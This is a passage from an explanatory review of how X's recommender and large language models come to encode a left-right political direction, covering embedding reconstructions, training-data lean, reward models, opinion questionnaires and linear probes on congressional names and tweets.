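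One remedy would be to rebuild the embedding from suggestions alone, by setting α to 1, and measure the correlation again. The main article gives the accuracy of that version (an AUC below 0.65) but not its correlation with the political scores. A low correlation would be hard to interpret, because there are only about four suggestion links for each account and 256 numbers to estimate. It might work better to compare the volunteers' positions along the political direction with where they placed themselves on an 11-point political scale, since those answers were not derived from whom they follow. The researchers already used the answers to check the political scores.

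The overlap is unlikely to explain everything. Interest in news was measured from the text of posts, with no information about follows, and still reached a correlation of 0.848, so the embedding evidently captures more than the data that went into it. Removing the political information also made the reconstruction 20.6 percent less informative about which held-back suggestions X had made. Because those suggestions are X's own output, this is the closest the study comes to tying the political direction to X's behaviour. However, a simple rule that suggested friends of friends would also produce politically sorted suggestions without using a political direction, since friends often share their politics.

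Faverjon and colleagues avoided the overlap by training their recommender on shared links instead of follows. It still learned political dimensions, so the effect does not depend on using follows twice. The match was weaker, at 0.62 in the early version compared with 0.887. The overlap could explain part of that gap, but so could the model's much smaller size and the different kind of behaviour it learned from.

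A defender of the study can also point out that X itself trains on follows, so the researchers used one of the recommender's real inputs, in the published formula. On this view, the result is a good prediction of what X's method will learn from French follows. That is a weaker claim than having measured what X's embedding contains. The paper's title makes the stronger claim, and so does the further argument that X is processing political opinions in the sense of European privacy law.

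Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that follows largely determine their reconstruction and that X also learns from likes, shares and other actions. They argue that if some of the inputs are enough for the recommender to learn users' ideology, the full system "retains this capability, at least locally". It is convincing that the full system could learn ideology, since likes and shares are political too and 256 dimensions leave plenty of room for it. But it may not do so in practice. Across X's hundreds of millions of users, language, country and interests would compete with politics for the same 256 numbers, as the recipe sites did in the toy table. With "at least locally", Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concede that the political order may hold only within a group like the one they studied.

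The researchers make a similar argument about the adjustments X applies after the embedding step. They say that if political traces survive these adjustments and appear in the final suggestions, the system as a whole has learned politics. That would follow if the traces came from the suggestions, but the correlation of 0.887 cannot show that they did, because 96 percent of the weight is on follows. The argument therefore rests mostly on the 20.6 percent loss of information.

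### X's published code in 2026

The study's data end in May 2024, and X has since rebuilt its main feed. X published new code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. According to Social Media Today, Elon Musk, X's owner, said the algorithm had been "purely AI" driven since the previous November.

In the documentation for its release of 15 May, X (2026) describes a system called Phoenix that chooses posts in two stages. In the retrieval stage, one neural network turns a user's features and history of likes, replies and shares into an embedding, and another turns each post into an embedding. The system selects the posts whose embeddings have the highest inner products with the user's. In the ranking stage, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) adapted from the language model Grok-1 takes the user's history and these posts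 as input. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, block its author and so on, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

TwHIN does not appear in this description. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the blogger helloai describes the old system as layers that different teams built over a decade, and the new one as a single transformer with "a handful of pipes around it". The retrieval stage still uses the inner product, but the embedding that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed no longer seems to play a role in choosing posts.

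Their data came from account suggestions, however, which the documentation covers in much less detail. It lists "who to follow" as one of the timeline's sources but doesn't explain how X scores the accounts. X could still be using TwHIN there, or could have replaced it with Phoenix or something else.

The published code is also only a guide to what X runs. The documentation page *Phoenix* describes it as representative of the internal model apart from certain optimisations for scale. In July 2026, TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had promised to open X's entire codebase and invite outsiders to check that it matches the running system. A fuller release on 13 August included the filters that hide posts and the actual weights in the ranking formula, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). X was still changing the code in early December,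 when Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* counted 211 files in the latest update.

The new design changes where a political direction could be, because TwHIN stores a position for each account, whereas Phoenix computes a user's position from recent behaviour. If that behaviour is politically one-sided, the position may well be too, since retrieval places users near posts they are likely to engage with. The ranking transformer is harder to predict because it can combine a user's history with a post in ways that no single inner product captures. A political direction in the retrieval stage therefore might not have a simple counterpart in the final ranking.

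Researchers may no longer need to reconstruct positions from outside the system. The May release includes a small, already trained version of Phoenix, which also uses embeddings of 256 numbers. Researchers could give it the engagement histories of volunteers who have stated their politics and look for a left-right direction in the numbers it computes. The positions would then come from the model and the political scores from the volunteers, instead of both coming from data on who follows whom. The small model has only two transformer layers, so researchers would still have to find the same direction in the full-size system before attributing it to X's feed.

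## How language models pick up political structure and a lean from their training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, needs only text. The model goes through billions of documents, predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. People's politics affects the words they choose, so a model that picks up a writer's politics early in a text can better predict the rest.

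### "Estate tax" and "death tax"

The legal name for the United States' tax on large inheritances is the estate tax, but opponents, most of them Republicans, often call it the death tax. Text that uses "death tax" is likely to go on to discuss repeal, family farms and small businesses, while text that uses "estate tax" is more likely to discuss exemptions and rates, or to argue about inherited wealth.

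Some invented figures illustrate how much the name of the tax helps a model predict what comes next. Suppose half the people who write about the tax want to abolish it and half want to keep it. The abolishers write "death tax" rather than "estate tax" 60 percent of the time, and the keepers 5 percent. After the words "tax should be", the abolishers write "repealed" 50 percent of the time and the keepers 2 percent. A model that ignores the name of the tax can do no better than give "repealed" a probability of 0.26. If the name is "death tax", the chance that the writer is an abolisher rises from 50 to 92 percent, and the probability of "repealed" rises to 0.46. If the name is "estate tax", the chance that the writer is an abolisher falls to 30 percent, and the probability of "repealed" falls to 0.16.

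In training, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. When that token is "repealed", the penalty is 1.94 bits at a probability of 0.26 and 1.11 bits at 0.46, so taking account of the word "death" saves 0.83 bits. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives the general formula:

log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens) = log p(xₜ) + Σₖ PMI(xₜ; xₜ₋ₖ | the tokens in between)

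Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely two tokens are to occur together than if they were unrelated. Each term in the sum measures how much including one more earlier token changes the prediction, given the tokens after it. In the example, the term is +0.83 bits for "death" and −0.68 bits for "estate".

A person who writes "death tax" is also more likely to defend gun ownership ten paragraphs later, and there are thousands of such pairs. Keeping a running estimate of the writer's position is more efficient than learning each pair as an isolated fact, because every clue can update the estimate and every later prediction can use it. The toy recommender learned its left-right factor for the same reason.

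Trained language models hold a lot of information about who supports whom. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) turned the survey answers of 3,880 Czechs into short self-descriptions that gave details such as age, district and income and ended "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Four OpenAI models returned a probability for each party. The combined probabilities came close to the official result. The models' training text includes material from after the election, so they may have learned the totals from it, but their predictions also followed the established links between social background and vote. The predictions were less reliable for individuals. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61 percent of the respondents a zero probability of having voted.

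### Why a concept becomes a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain mathematically why this would happen. A model could instead store a writer's politics in a nonlinear form that no single direction would capture.

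Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model, which works much like a recommender. The model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and has another list g(y) for every token y. It scores each token by the inner product of the two lists and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible tokens y′. Jiang and colleagues assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. The words "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determine that the next word is about royalty but don't determine its gender. Some pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen", differ in only one concept. That concept is linear if the step from one token to the other, such as g(king) − g(queen), points in the same direction for every pair that differs only in that concept, including "man" and "woman". A political version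 would compare the step from "estate tax" to "death tax" with the step from "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal alien", if we treat each phrase as one token.

The first of their two arguments uses odds. If we divide one token's probability by another's, the sums cancel, and the logarithm of the result is f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). Suppose that in a given text the odds of the right-wing term against the left-wing one are the same for taxes as for immigration. Then the two steps have the same inner product with f(x). If this is true for every text that doesn't settle which side the writer is on, the two steps must be identical, at least in the part of the space that those texts cover. Real language will rarely meet this condition exactly, because some partisan terms become more popular than others.

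The second argument doesn't assume equal odds. Some texts settle the writer's side, and in the idealised model the other side's term then has a probability of zero. The formula can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Many sets of numbers would achieve this, but gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a model's numbers, tends towards the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The same texts affect every pair of tokens that differ in this concept, so the steps from one token to the other all turn towards that direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between these steps approaches 1.

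The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, so the paper also reports experiments. In small models trained on artificial data with three to seven concepts, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. In the language model LLaMA-2, steps for the same concept also pointed in similar directions, though less closely, and steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Politics fits the theory's assumptions less well than gender does, because political positions vary by degree and "death tax" differs from "estate tax" in tone as well as in politics. The theory makes a linear political direction in a language model plausible, but researchers still have to test whether one exists.

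Images with captions can also teach a model political associations. CLIP and similar models learn to place a picture near the text that describes it. Boisnard (2026), in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, drew a line from the phrase "apolitical neutral" to the phrase "political engaged" in three of these models and measured where 301 artworks fell along it. In Google's SigLIP, 59.4 percent fell on the engaged side, compared with 4 percent in OpenCLIP. African masks scored highest in SigLIP, while OpenAI's CLIP classed them as apolitical. The percentages depend on where the zero point falls, and the line does not distinguish left from right. But the models order the same pictures very differently, so their political associations must depend partly on each model's training data and method.

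### The same structure with a different default

In the tax example, half the writers wanted to abolish the tax. Suppose only a quarter do. The model still learns that "death tax" is a sign of an abolisher, and when the phrase appears, it gives an 80 percent chance that the writer is one. But when nothing in the text indicates the writer's side, it now gives "repealed" a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.26. The political structure is the same, but the default output has moved towards the people who want to keep the tax. A model can therefore acquire a lean from the mix of its training text even if it represents both sides accurately.

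Later training can also change what a model does with information it already encodes. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether social media posts were true, varying only the poster's job. In OLMo-2 32B, an open model, a simple classifier could read the job from the activations almost perfectly at every stage of training. Before further training, a lower-status job pushed the model slightly towards "true", and afterwards it pushed the model slightly towards "false". The effect was under one percentage point, and only one open training recipe produced it among those they could test properly. The same thing could happen with political information.

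### What is in the training text

Few developers publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used three model families whose developers do: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of documents, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models classify the rest as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

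| Data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

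Well over 90 percent of every dataset is neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by a much larger margin in the data for later training stages. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because when the sorting method was tested on news articles labelled by people, it identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. A separate count based on the known leanings of news sites showed the same imbalance in the three pretraining datasets the researchers could check this way.

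Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, in 72 wordings, 30 times each. They used the answers to calculate how strongly the model supported each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration, and calculated the same figure for the training documents. The correlation between model and data averaged 0.88, although for Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

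The researchers acknowledge that this correlation cannot show that the data caused the answers. The positions expressed in the pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably match another developer's data about as well as its own. We would expect this result if models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text, but we would also expect it if some policies were popular in most English text and, for different reasons, in most models' answers.

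An experiment that changes the training data gives better evidence of cause. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues continued training existing models on left-wing or right-wing text, and the models' answers to a political questionnaire moved towards the side the text came from. Ceron and colleagues describe the shifts found in this line of research as slight. Even before the extra training, Google's BERT and its relatives gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models, perhaps because they were trained on more books and less web text. The experiment remains important, although those models are now very old.

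It is less clear when in pretraining a political lean appears. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training, but they measured social stereotypes, such as those about gender and nationality, rather than political lean. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7 percent of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language, and changed little afterwards. Political associations may well form early too, since they also come from words that occur together, but there seems to be no comparable study of politics. Yahia and colleagues also found that the effect of mixing two datasets was hard to predict. On one test, a 75/25 mixture produced stronger stereotypes than either dataset alone. A developer rebalancing the training text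 to remove a political lean might have the same difficulty.

### Before and after further training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an aligned model by training it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from a large US voter survey to both versions of three models, and placed the answers on a scale where people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06. The base models mostly scored near the centre, while the aligned versions all scored around −2.75. The researchers concluded that the further training creates the lean or greatly amplifies it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a similar shift in three families of open models.

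Ceron and colleagues found instead that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before further training, but more weakly. The two findings are easier to reconcile if base models' answers are partly noise. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that base models often produce incoherent answers, which would pull their scores towards the centre even if they had a lean. In an extreme case, Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the base version of Mistral Nemo because it chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", for every policy. The other three base models passed this check, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

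In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well models predicted real party manifestos and speeches instead of asking the models questions. This method works equally well for base models. In each of ten languages, they ranked five families of parties from 0 (worst predicted) to 4 (best), so each family would average 2 if a model predicted them all equally well. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. But conservatives scored above both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. The models therefore predicted text from the large mainstream parties best, which is different from a simple lean to the left.

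Further training hardly changed this pattern. On speeches from the European Parliament, the correlation between base and aligned models' scores for the parties was 0.99. But the test measures how predictable a text is, and unusual vocabulary can make a text hard to predict whatever its politics. A model could easily remain just as familiar with a party's language while its answers to political questions change. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a related argument based on the internals of one model, where alignment training left partisan structure intact.

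### Reward models

Preferences between answers can introduce a lean of their own. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one comes out higher. The usual formula is

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. An answer that scores two points more than its rival has an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. If the people making the comparisons tend to prefer left-leaning answers, the reward model will pass that preference on, even if nobody intended it.

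Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, written in a similar style. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was especially large on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

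They then trained reward models from Pythia to score true statements above false ones, using general knowledge and science questions from which they had removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. Differences in style between true and false statements explained little of this, except in one dataset generated by language models.

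The lean could have come from Pythia itself. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the preferences of the language model they start from. They had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Neither word measures political lean, but if political preferences carry over in the same way, pretraining and reward models are not fully independent sources of lean. The lean could also have arisen because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the political statements, made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

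Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted the scores of seven reward models into answers to US opinion surveys and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a general left lean. The study appears to share two reward models with that of Fulay and colleagues, so the difference in results probably comes from the tests. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two statements scored higher, while Elle compared the full spread of answers to a question. On Elle's test, a model with only weak preferences would spread its answers widely and so resemble the most divided groups.

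### Asking models for their opinions

Most research on political lean has given models questionnaires designed for people, often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks for agreement or disagreement with statements such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". These studies usually find that aligned models answer to the left of centre. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found the same with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice test, and larger models agreed most with left-leaning parties. But in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), two recent open model families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, gave default answers close to the centre.

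In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues objected that the test format itself may produce the result. Researchers often force a model to choose an option when it would otherwise decline or give both sides, and its choice can depend on how they do so. When Röttger and colleagues let models answer freely, the answers often changed again. According to Lerner and Yvon, two other groups independently found the method fragile, and even reversing "agree or disagree" to "disagree or agree" can alter an answer. A model's forced answers may therefore have little to do with what it writes for an ordinary user.

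The objection is strongest against a single questionnaire with one wording. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models the voter survey in several wordings, and the models that kept answering were fairly consistent across versions (agreement was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When addressed as language models instead of being asked to play a voter, several refused to take a position, but those that still answered mostly gave similar answers. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found less stability on 24 mostly international issues, with only 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue keeping the same position under every kind of prompt. The language of the prompt made the most difference, and in disputes between two countries, models tended to favor the country whose language was used in the question.

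A model's measured political position can depend on the test and the topic, even when its answers are stable. Aldahoul and colleagues also asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress. Compared with real legislators, most models fell between the two parties on the main dimension, but compared with ordinary voters, every model was on the Democratic side. The two tests also ranked the models differently. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative in the Congress test and among the most liberal in the voter survey, while the opposite was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. Averages also hide differences between topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare and immigration but strongly conservative ones on policing.

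Open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use. Lerner and Yvon report that when Röttger and colleagues (2025) had models write about debated issues, the texts were closer to the positions of Democrats than of Republicans. This suggests that forced choices do not create the whole lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns, and seven of eight models scored on the left, from 19 to 39 on a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). The eighth, Grok, scored on the right, but its average was not statistically different from zero. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models react to 4,600 social media posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries, and found that support varied by model and country. Researchers often use another language model to judge which side a free-text answer favours, and that model may have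 a lean of its own.

Developers have built open-ended tests as well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades ChatGPT's answers to questions with different political slants, checking for problems such as one-sided coverage or opinions presented as the model's own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model matching requests from the left and the right and compares the quality of its help. Because the companies choose the prompts and define fairness themselves, outside tests remain necessary. These evaluations also measure something different from a questionnaire. A model that writes equally good essays for and against gun control would do well on Anthropic's test, even if it always chose the liberal answer on a forced-choice survey.

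## Finding the liberal-conservative direction with linear probes

Linear probes are the usual way to test whether a language model has a political direction. Researchers run a trained model on inputs whose political positions they know, record its activations, and fit a linear formula that predicts the positions from the activations. If the formula also predicts positions for inputs left out of the fitting, the activations contain political information that a linear formula can extract.

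### Probing with lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues used the 552 politicians of the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including mid-term replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. They asked the model to generate a statement by each politician and supplied the first words of the answer, "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of this prompt, before the model wrote anything itself.

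The three models the researchers studied each have 32 layers, with 32 attention heads per layer. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained a separate probe for every head, 1,024 per model.

A probe multiplies each of a head's activations by a weight and adds up the results, the same inner product that recommenders use. Suppose a head had only two activations and the weights were 0.3 and −0.2. A senator with activations (−1, 1) would get a predicted score of −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, on the liberal side, and one with (2, −0.5) would get 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, on the conservative side. The weights define a direction in the activation space, the one along which the predicted score rises fastest.

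Kim and colleagues chose the weights by ridge regression, which makes this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation for politician *i*, yᵢ is that politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and θ is the probe's weights. The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with 128 weights trained on only 276 politicians could otherwise fit quirks of those people. Setting λ to 1 instead of 0 raised the best result for Llama-2 from 0.818 to 0.854.

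Those figures come from testing the probe on politicians it had not been fitted to. The researchers split the 552 politicians at random into two halves, fitted the probe to one half, predicted the scores of the other, and then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual scores.

| Rank correlation with known scores | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7b | Vicuna-7b |
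|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Average prediction of the best 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head with shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, without retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Heads with accurate probes were most common in the middle of the network, where many probes in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks able to fit curves, did hardly any better, so a straight line captures nearly everything that these methods can find. Shuffling the scores among the politicians gives a chance baseline. This baseline is above zero because it is the best of 1,024 attempts, but it is far below 0.85.

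In another control, Kim and colleagues replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which oscillates about three times between the liberal and conservative ends. A probe that follows left-right order should fit these values badly, and the best correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. They probably stayed that high because the new values still partly separate the parties. For example, sin(10*y*) is 0.76 for a Democrat at −0.4 and −0.96 for a Republican at 0.5.

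Kim and colleagues used news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores, to test whether the probes had merely picked up scores that the models had memorised in training. They had the models begin a report by each of 400 outlets and applied the probes trained on lawmakers unchanged. The predictions still followed the outlets' Ad Fontes ratings fairly closely. This makes memorised scores an unlikely explanation, but memorised reputations remain a likely one, since plenty of text describes Fox News and Rand Paul as conservative.

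Kim and colleagues also applied the probes to essays, one token at a time. In Mistral's essay on abortion, the probes' output was liberal at "a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body" and conservative where the essay set out the opposing view. The essay contained no politician's name that the probes could have relied on. These are individual examples, and the researchers leave a systematic test to later work.

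### How much comes from party alone

As with Barberá's scores from Twitter follows, most of a correlation of 0.85 across a whole Congress can come from separating the two parties, which are about equal in size and have scores that hardly overlap. A probe that placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but ordered the members of each party at random, would already reach a rank correlation of 0.75. A correlation of only about 0.4 within each party would raise the overall figure to 0.85.

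In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-2 and the newer Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. To test how much a politician's name contributes on its own, Nourji added a version in which the prompt told the model to write the name backwards. Probes trained on the activations from this task reached correlations of 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 for the political prompt. The name is therefore enough to produce most of the correlation, and the figures are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give. The political prompt adds something, perhaps the ordering of politicians within each party.

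In the name-reversal task, the model also encodes political information it doesn't need. A probe can estimate Rand Paul's voting record from the activations, even though that record has no bearing on how to spell "Paul" backwards.

### Probing with congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, posted from September 2016 to February 2023, instead of prompts built around names. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of one tweet at a time, recorded the 4,096 numbers each layer produced at the last token, and trained a probe for each layer to predict the author's party. The probes used logistic regression, which resembles ridge regression but predicts one of two categories instead of a score.

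The AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose slowly to about 0.945 by the last layer. At layer 18, where Tam later altered the model's activations, it was 0.935 on held-out tweets.

The probe reads only the last token, whose activations in the early layers contain almost no information about the rest of the tweet. Attention heads add that information layer by layer, so any property of a whole text would be hard to detect from the last token in the early layers. The low figures there therefore do not mean that a tweet's words are a poor guide to party.

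When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. This accuracy is not directly comparable with an AUC, but the gap between the parties' probe scores gives a rough estimate of the probe's accuracy. Along the probe's direction, the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width and the parties had equally many tweets, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83 percent of tweets correctly.

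Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. That is probably right, but the comparison favours the probe. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe was trained on about 152,000 tweets labelled with the correct party, while the model answered without examples. Some of the probe's advantage could come from those examples. Training an ordinary word-counting classifier on the same tweets would help test this. If it also classified about 83 percent correctly, the probe's result would be little evidence of what the model itself had learned.

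### Recognising authors instead of politics

If Tam's tweets are divided at random, a probe can do well by recognising who wrote each tweet. The average member probably wrote a couple of hundred tweets, so most authors will be in both the training and the test data. Kim and colleagues' data on lawmakers' names does not have this problem, because each politician appears only once and the test half contains only people the probe has never seen.

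Tam gives Senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweet, which he posts every December, as an example of a tweet with no partisan signal. A probe trained on one year's greeting could still label the next year's greeting Republican, because the phrase had that label in the training data. The same could happen with a member's home town, favourite hashtag or way of signing off.

One precaution is to keep all of a member's tweets in the same fold. Tam describes the cross-validation as five-fold but does not say whether the folds separate authors, and neither does the follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*. Tam also found that the probe's direction was stable from fold to fold, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 or more in the later layers, but probes trained on the same authors would probably have similar directions whether they had learned politics or personal style.

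A control task could measure the size of the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed control tasks for grammar probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the two accuracies are close, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers cannot tell whether the probe has used the property they care about or something spurious.

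For the tweets, the equivalent would be to assign each member of Congress a party by coin toss and label all of that member's tweets with it. A probe that still predicted the random parties on held-out tweets would be identifying authors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method to check whether its probes detect anything beyond position in a model's written reasoning, giving all activations at the same position the same random label.

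*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this kind of control task is a poor match for real language because a pure memoriser performs best on it. The objection matters less here, because the control would need to measure memorisation of authors. Kim and colleagues' shuffled scores rule out luck, but they cannot measure this memorisation because shuffling also breaks the link between a politician's score and everything that goes with it, including party and reputation.

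Even a probe tested on new authors might rely on something that is only correlated with party. For example, Democrats represent more big cities than Republicans do, and legislators tweet about the places they represent.

### Readable information and the main structure

Because a probe is trained with labels, it can find political information that makes up only a small part of the activations. A successful probe shows that this information can be read from the activations, but the model might still arrange texts mainly by topic, length or tone.

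Besides training a probe, Tam subtracted the average activation for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican tweets at layer 18. The resulting direction separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's AUC as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but there is a simpler explanation.

Suppose Republican tweets average 2 points higher than Democratic tweets on one number, with a standard deviation of 5 within each party, and 1 point higher on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the line between the averages mostly follows the first number and has an AUC of 0.64. A trained probe also uses a single direction, but it puts nearly all its weight on the second number and reaches 0.93. The low figure for the difference of averages suggests that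 party is a fairly small part of what distinguishes one congressional tweet from another.

If this explanation is right, the simple method should do much better on texts that differ in little except politics. For *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics and ran them through eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the difference of averages reached a detection score of 0.92, close to a trained probe's 0.96, but in the smallest Llama model it reached only 0.75, compared with the probe's 0.93.

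Hu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the activations vary most, without using labels for which statement is left-wing. This is a closer test of whether politics is the main structure. In four of the eight models, the score was between 0.50 and 0.54, about as good as guessing. It reached 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, so in those two models left versus right seems to be the largest difference between the matched statements.

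*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along the direction of greatest variation, both for texts about the economy and for texts about globalisation. But the researchers in both studies chose political texts on limited topics. Such texts differ in few ways besides their politics, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model arranges text in general.

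### European politicians and parties

Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. Their left-right scores were estimated from roll-call votes by a method similar to DW-NOMINATE. The best correlations were 0.415 for Llama-2, 0.667 for Llama 3.1 and 0.458 for Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the 116th Congress.

The age of the data does not explain the gap, because probes for American Congresses from the same years scored between 0.798 and 0.874. Nourji suggests that English-language text mentions most European members less often, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that left and right in the European Parliament may not match the American divide. Party probably matters too. In the United States, a politician's party is widely known and gives a good idea of where to place them. The members of the European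 Parliament came from 15 countries, each with its own parties, so a model needs to link each name to a party and each party to a position.

The same heads tended to work best for both legislatures. Nourji ranked the heads by how well they predicted American scores and again by how well they predicted European scores, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from the name-reversal task correlated less closely with the political ones, at 0.48 to 0.62. This is some evidence that the same components handle political information about both legislatures. But a head's 128 numbers can encode many directions, so the American and European directions could differ even within the same head.

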